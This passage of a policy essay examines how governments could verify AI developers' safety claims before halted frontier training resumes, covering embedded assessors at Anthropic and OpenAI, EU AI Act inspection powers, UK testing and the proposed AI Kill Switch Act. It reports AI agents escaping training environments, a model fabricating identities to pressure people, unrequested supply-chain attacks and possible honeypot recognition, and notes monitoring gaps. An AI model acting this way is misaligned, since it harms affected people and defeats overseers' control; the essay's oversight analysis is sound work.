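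Anthropic's cooperation is voluntary. Its policy provides for risk reports every three to six months, but according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive outside reviews, and can change the policy at any time. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the May reviews and of an October review of the misalignment section, though it redacted nothing in either case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the internal report alone. An authority would need the right to publish its objections without the developer's consent.

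### Evidence that the reviewer never sees

METR found the flaws in the survey because Anthropic had given it the questions. The published sentence gave no hint of the missing answer, which METR learned about from correspondence with the company. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument but can't find a result the developer left out unless something in the document points to it or the reviewer happens to ask.

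Supporters of this view answer that the developer could register its tests, pass marks and number of attempts with the authority before running the tests. That would deal with the best-of-five problem. In the case of the survey, if Anthropic had committed beforehand to reporting first answers or to following up with everyone, nobody would have had to wonder how the selective follow-up affected the results. But a developer can try a test privately and register it once it knows the result, so registration is more useful if the authority adds some tests of its own at the last minute.

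A duty to disclose every result would also cover the private trials, but taken literally it would overwhelm the reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first pass of the company's widest search for escapes flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. A more practical rule would require a complete index of the tests that the developer ran on each checkpoint, with dates and outcomes, from which the reviewer could request anything. The index would also make the unravelling argument applicable, because the authority would know what evidence exists and could treat a refusal to share it as a sign that it is unfavourable.

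The developer's executives could swear that the index and the safety case are complete. METR's checklist, a rough model for this, includes a statement that the company knows of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be of dangerous autonomous action. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the company's answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. A sworn version would give the person signing a strong reason to ask around first. It should require reasonable inquiry, because otherwise an executive could avoid liability by knowing little.

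Some of the penalties already exist. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet two laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, and large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it resumes halted training, to set its tests in advance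 or to hand over every result.

The Californian fine is small compared with the cost of a halt. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $137 million a day, so leaving 1% of it idle for one day would cost more than the maximum fine for one violation. The fine deters even less because a violation may never be caught. The European fine, which is set as a percentage, is a stronger deterrent.

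Penalties also do little about sincere mistakes. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. California's law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which might well cover a letter like this. The exemption is sensible, since companies that feared punishment for every error would write less, but an authority that had relied on the letter would still have been misled.

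Staff could reveal what a developer's documents leave out. California's law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the state or federal authorities. It does not cover everyone who might notice a missing test. The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three researchers shows that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting sensitive information or punishing people for speaking up. Protection would be stronger if the law expressly let any employee give confidential material to the body deciding whether to lift the halt, without this ever counting as a leak.

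David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the same week as those firings. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies are not being nearly careful enough and that new rules or laws will not suffice without a change of culture. Robinson would have been an obvious person to draft a safety case, so his view deserves weight. Such documents can still be useful, because thezvi thinks the report on Astra, of which Robinson was the lead writer, already showed careful readers that things were badly wrong.

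The companies' positions on new law are mixed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do and to supporting state laws in the meantime. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law, according to thezvi, who did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Depending on the wording, a federal law could replace California's penalties and staff protections with weaker ones.

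All these remedies depend on someone at the company knowing what is missing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published its February report, which had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, during that period. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap by then, an executive could honestly have sworn that the classifiers covered everything, and a reviewer who asked which traffic bypassed them would have received the same wrong answer.

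## The view that independent assessors should work inside the laboratories

A reviewer can't ask about a gap that nobody at the company has noticed, but an assessor who can search the company's systems may find it. With Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, for example, an assessor with access to the logs could have compared the number of exchanges on the human feedback platforms in a week with the number of those the classifiers had scanned, and asked why the two differed.

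That is the main argument for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory, use its internal systems and talk to its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in a September 2026 essay on slowing down AI development, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Under his proposal, every frontier company would give a team such as METR ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

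Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing more safety information would not replace assessors inside the laboratories, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see this information in confidence can instead publish reasoned conclusions about it. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wants evaluators to have roughly the access of an employee who studies similar questions, ideally including training code and the company's simulation tools.

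Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, needs more than a copy of the finished model for its planned work at OpenAI. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking the first claim requires training data and records of what the training rewarded, and checking the third requires records of what models did inside the company.

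An embedded team would also save time. After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR and a colleague from Redwood at first had only two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. A team that already knew the systems could start work on the first day of a halt.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's precedent was banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison works for daily presence and confidential access. But the examiners inside the largest US national banks work for a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and makes obstructing an examination a crime. The agency can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

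METR has only the rights that its agreement with Anthropic gives it. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion, and regards the comparison with a government regulator as badly misleading. The objection seems right about authority. If METR found that a restart was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic and probably the public, but Anthropic would decide what to do.

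Banks fund the Comptroller's office through compulsory fees, so a supervisor can be funded by the firms it supervises if they can't choose whether or whom to pay. METR may do better than the bank examiners on openness, since the examiners' reports on individual banks mostly stay confidential.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving access to six METR staff. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence them. The six staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

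CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is using its first-tier access to check the conclusions on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

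These terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Another source said that information a company treats as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators be able to disclose redactions and limits on their access.

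Anthropic's terms improve on those METR had accepted elsewhere that year. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it appeared. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

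Even a redaction right limited to non-public information can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. A second reader should see evidence that is this hard to interpret.

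Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator that can keep the details confidential.

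McCandlish's argument makes it harder to treat a redaction as a bad sign. Suppose, as before, that a regulator starts with a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and that a developer with an unsafe system would redact the key evidence 80% of the time. If developers with safe systems did this only 5% of the time, a redaction would raise the regulator's estimate to 80%. If they did it 60% of the time to protect trade secrets, it would rise only to 25%. (The numbers are illustrative.) So METR's right to criticise redactions is useful mainly when METR can say whether the missing evidence supports its conclusion, and the November report could at least say which conclusions depended on that evidence.

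### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. California had sued OpenAI shortly before the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

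OpenAI offers assessors checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, depending on the task. The details differ a lot between assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms and quotes both Apollo's and OpenAI's descriptions. Transluce gives its own conditions in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

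| Assessor | Question | Time and people | Access | Publication | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues |
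| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI chooses whom; publishing what they say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
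| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, how well the monitoring works | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
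| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, to help with debugging and alignment | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public | Unclear |

Attestation is the least familiar of these terms. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible reason, since a passing remark may be wrong. But conversations are most valuable where no document exists, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish what it heard.

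Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction matters even more for halts, because a model still in training is internal by definition. If OpenAI halted a training run and Transluce examined the model under these terms, the public would learn nothing from Transluce about whether to restart the run. However, Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

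In September, after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. Transluce says its access is not comparable to this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Under the terms Apollo announced, OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

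Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. The lack of access to Slack is a serious omission, since staff may mention a fault to each other long before anyone writes a report about it.

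OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's.

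In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. Anthropic says it promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it promised to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies this, but the accord seems weak, because a company could apparently keep such a promise with an assessor who saw only what the company had selected.

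### Staff who talk to assessors

The rules on conversations matter more now that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, and outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a laboratory that couldn't would also be dangerous.

Embedded assessment, though, depends on what OpenAI employees now expect to happen if they speak frankly with an assessor. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An engineer without that approval could therefore report a hidden fault to Apollo only with the company's knowledge.

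OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Neither would much reassure an engineer who fears for their job. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. A simple fix would be to let any employee speak to an assessor in private, with the same protection they would need when going to a regulator. The assessor could still have to confirm the information before publishing it.

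### How independent the assessors are

The developer picks the assessor in all five arrangements, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends, though it is supposed to screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Even without a bad motive, a company that knows several evaluators will prefer the ones it finds reasonable to work with.

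Gyges goes further and argues that METR isn't independent of Anthropic in any meaningful sense. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under similar rules.

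The reply is that few people understand frontier training well enough to assess it, and most of them know each other. Excluding everyone with a friend at a laboratory might leave nobody competent. This is a decent argument for tolerating some ties for now, but not for letting the company choose its assessors. OpenAI's protocol at least includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also show that METR can publish harsh criticism of a company it deals with closely, but readers can't tell from them what METR might have left out.

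Money seems to be less of a problem than access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and tokens. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover computing and equipment. But Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and it surely knows that a harsh report could make it harder to negotiate the details, which are still open. Goodfire is less independent. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

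A company has something to lose if it ends an arrangement like this. Anthropic has publicly presented METR's presence as a reason to trust the company, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, so expelling METR would be a scandal. This protects METR against an open break, but less so against slow replies or a request for access that goes unanswered for a month, because these are hard to make into news stories.

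The size of the teams is also a concern. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He says that what they find will be real, but the rest will be "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

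How much a small team of assessors would miss depends on what it is looking for. Suppose the team can inspect a random tenth of a company's training environments. If 30 environments reward cheating, the chance of missing all of them is about 4%, so the team would probably discover the problem. If only one is faulty, the chance of missing it is 90%. OpenAI's September escape went through a single misconfigured service. A small team can therefore judge how carefully a company works in general, provided that the team chooses the sample, but its failure to find a fault is weak evidence that a particular system has none.

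### What a deciding body would need to change

None of the OpenAI pilots assesses whether it is safe to resume halted work. The closest is METR's examination of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the run that OpenAI restarted in August. If so, METR will be looking for misbehaviour months too late to inform the restart. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are also longer than the 11 days for which OpenAI stopped frontier training in September. To be much help in lifting a halt, an assessor would have to be in place before it began, as METR now is at Anthropic.

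If a regulator had to approve each restart and wanted to rely on embedded assessors, it should appoint them itself. The company could object to a person over security or a conflict of interest, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but the regulator would rule on the objection. Otherwise a company could try several assessors and present the most sympathetic one, which would be like reporting only the best of five tests. The regulator should also pay the assessors, out of a fee that every frontier developer owes whether or not it likes the results. METR's refusal of payment is admirable, but it means that donors, rather than anyone responsible for public safety, largely determine how many people METR can send.

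Assessors need the company's cooperation, but at present the company loses little by being slow. If a halt stopped work until the assessors had reported, every day of delay would hurt the company, and it would have a strong interest in answering their questions. It would also have a strong interest in hurrying them, so the regulator would have to decide when they have had enough time.

The assessors would send the regulator their complete findings. Transluce already plans something similar, but its unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company that wants to proceed. Sending the same report to a regulator would require no new kind of access. The company could still ask for redactions in the public version, but it should not be allowed to fix problems before the regulator learns of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what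 safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws, since publishing an unfixed flaw invites an attack. But a regulator needs to know how many flaws the assessors found and whether the company has fixed them, because a large number suggests that others remain.

It is less clear whether the assessors should have to answer the resumption question themselves. If each reports only on its own topic, nobody may be responsible for issues that fall between topics. For example, none of the four questions at OpenAI is mainly about whether a model could break out of its training environment, though that happened in July and September. But whether a 1% chance of a serious escape is acceptable isn't a technical question, and an unelected nonprofit has no special claim to settle it.

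It would be reasonable for the assessors to give their own estimate for each claim in the company's safety case, such as the claim that the monitors and the automatic stop will fail no more than 10% of the time, and for the regulator to decide whether the total risk is tolerable. The assessors would have to be allowed to answer that they could not tell, provided they explained what access or time they had lacked. As long as the burden of proof stays with the developer, that answer would leave the halt in place.

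## The view that governments need their own power to inspect and test

A regulator that appoints and pays its own assessors still needs the company to let them in. If the company can refuse or delay, the regulator learns only what the contract allows. A halt that lasts until the company has proved its case reduces the problem, because refusing access then prolongs the halt. But the regulator needs evidence to order the halt, and more to defend the order if the company challenges it in court. It also needs a way to get evidence when the company would rather accept a few weeks' delay than reveal it.

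Supporters of this view want governments to have both the legal power to compel evidence and their own staff to test models. A regulator that can demand documents still needs testers to check them, and those testers can examine only what the company offers unless the regulator can compel more.

Even a crude test can be more informative than a good one whose result the developer has selected. In the earlier example, a pass on a test that half of unsafe systems would pass lowered the chance of danger from 20% to about 12%, while a pass reported by a developer that would have reported a pass whatever happened did not lower it at all.

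### What European law allows

The European Commission could not compel access to a frontier model until August 2026. In May, according to The Decoder, OpenAI offered it a new model for cybersecurity work, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced no access. In Europe, only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested that model directly. In July, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the Commission was still relying on access it had to negotiate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe.

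The AI Act gives the European Commission three main powers over the makers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a company is complying, and the company "shall supply" what it asks for. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's answers are insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including access to source code. Under *Article 93*, it can request safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

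The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. Access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Testers can inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, which stops the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the broad access powers in its comments on a draft.

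On paper, these terms are much better than those that embedded assessors have negotiated. The Commission chooses the experts and rules on any objection from a company that an expert isn't independent. It must take into account any contract the expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. That would count against METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't bar them, but the people with the most experience of frontier laboratories will often have the most awkward interests to declare.

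Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. Articles 91 to 93, which cover the models, do not give it these powers. The AI Office may therefore find it harder to question an engineer who knows that a monitor was switched off than to obtain the source code.

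In urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement, the Commission can also order interim measures before it finishes investigating, including keeping a model off the market. The article that creates this power doesn't specify what evidence should end such an order. The regulation is clearer about closed cases, which the Commission can reopen if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A law on resumption decisions should copy that provision, so that a company could lose its permission to resume if it got a halt lifted with a misleading safety case.

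### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them in the week of 24 August. One set of questions, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed writing to more than 30 companies, and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

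Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Under Article 91, the makers of general-purpose models don't have the choice to ignore one.

By mid-September, after more incidents, the Commission was also preparing secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it sent both companies questions about their agents' break-ins. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

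Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

So far, the Commission has used its power to ask questions and has not announced any tests of its own on either company's models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days after the first letters, and the replies about the break-ins came almost eight weeks after the company resumed frontier training on 1 October. This pace is fairly normal for a new enforcement body, but it is much too slow for halts that last days or weeks, unless a halt can't end until the regulator has finished.

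### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it tests only what companies agree to provide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, also works through agreements. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Mollenkamp, in CQ-Roll Call, describes those reviews as voluntary.

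The British institute has nevertheless found things the developers' own accounts did not convey. In August, it reported a test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic first blamed its own incidents on a misconfigured environment, but that explanation is hard to apply to this behavior.

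The institute's tests of Astra are even more useful because they can be compared with OpenAI's. The tests used a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and nobody had asked for them. Their targets were outside the scope of the task.

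OpenAI's honeypot had ranked the two models the other way round, as Sol often went for forbidden targets and Astra never did. Astra may have recognised the trap. Alternatively, because the institute counted completed attacks, Sol may have tried as often as Astra in its test but lacked the skill to finish. Either way, a regulator that had seen only the honeypot result would have wrongly concluded that Astra reliably stays within its limits.

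These results are also the best argument against compulsory testing. The institute got early access with safeguards switched off, and found embarrassing behaviour, without any legal power to require that access. Companies may be more open with a body that can't punish them. But OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to these tests when the institute had no say over whether they could proceed. A company that expected a bad result, and knew that the result could prolong a halt, would have much more reason to limit or decline the tests. The Commission's experience with Mythos Preview shows that a company can be open with one government's testers while being slow with another's.

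### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict an AI system or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself.

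The Secretary could give the order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities or actions from monitors, pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Under the bill's text, a test showing that a system could cause a catastrophe would not be enough, although the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

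The bill has no procedure for lifting a halt. Within 48 hours of the order, a company could petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days. After that, the Secretary could presumably withdraw the order at any time, with or without evidence. The bill does not require the company to show that it has fixed the problem.

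The 48-hour window is particularly unsuitable for deciding whether to resume. Two days after an incident, hardly anyone knows what went wrong. METR and Redwood needed six days on site to study the July attack, and they did not examine its causes in training. A company would have to make its case before it had any evidence about repairs. The appeals court would review whether the Secretary had been right to issue the order, not whether the system had since become safe.

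The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony, take evidence under oath and investigate abroad where the law allowed. Officials could also inspect the company's premises after an order, but only to check that it had complied. No clause lets the government run the model. The most useful provision for a resumption decision is probably the duty to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), because testers could examine these later if another law gave them access.

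Violating an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, about a seventh of the $137 million a day that Anthropic's computing deals would cost if spread over ten years. This penalty is a far stronger deterrent than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but a company in a close race might still consider paying it.

Few of the halts described earlier would clearly fall under the bill. It covers companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If that threshold applies to each model separately, the bill would exclude models still in training and most newly released ones, although the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year. The definition of an incident also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a test of hacking skills,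 so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover it. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one attack. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, at least a week before OpenAI disclosed what its models had done, so the attack can't have inspired it. That may explain why the draft fits the attack so poorly.

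The bill would be much more useful with a few clauses keeping the order in force until the company had given the agency working access to the preserved model, the agency had tested both the model and the repairs, and the Secretary had published reasons for lifting the order. The bill would also have to cover models that companies use or train only internally.

### Audits under state law

Some American states have turned to outside audits, as Illinois has with SB 315. When an audit is compulsory, a company can't refuse an outside review, and the state doesn't have to recruit its own testers. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire an auditor.

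A regularly scheduled audit would rarely fall within a halt, so a state would have to require a special one before work resumed. As with embedded assessors, the audit's value would depend on who picked the auditor and whether the state got the full report.

State audit laws may not last either. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft that House members released in June, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp. If Congress did that without creating a federal right to inspect, outsiders would know less than before.

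### Objections and replies

Giving a government access creates another place from which secrets can leak. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would protect a powerful hacking model, its spokesperson gave no specifics, The Decoder reported. Stolen weights would be a disaster for safety as well as for the company. But inspectors can work on the company's machines, under its physical security, without needing their own copy of a model. The EU's rules already allow access to the hosting infrastructure. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and the Kill Switch bill would exempt what companies submit from freedom of information laws.

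Switching off the company's logs of what inspectors do is harder to defend on security grounds, because the company then couldn't tell an inspector from a thief using an inspector's stolen password. A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to control the logs and let the company's security staff see them only if there was evidence of a breach.

Governments also hire slowly and pay less than the laboratories. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The British institute's results show that a government can build a competent team, though others may not. A regulator that lacks expertise can appoint outside experts, who also benefit from the power to compel access.

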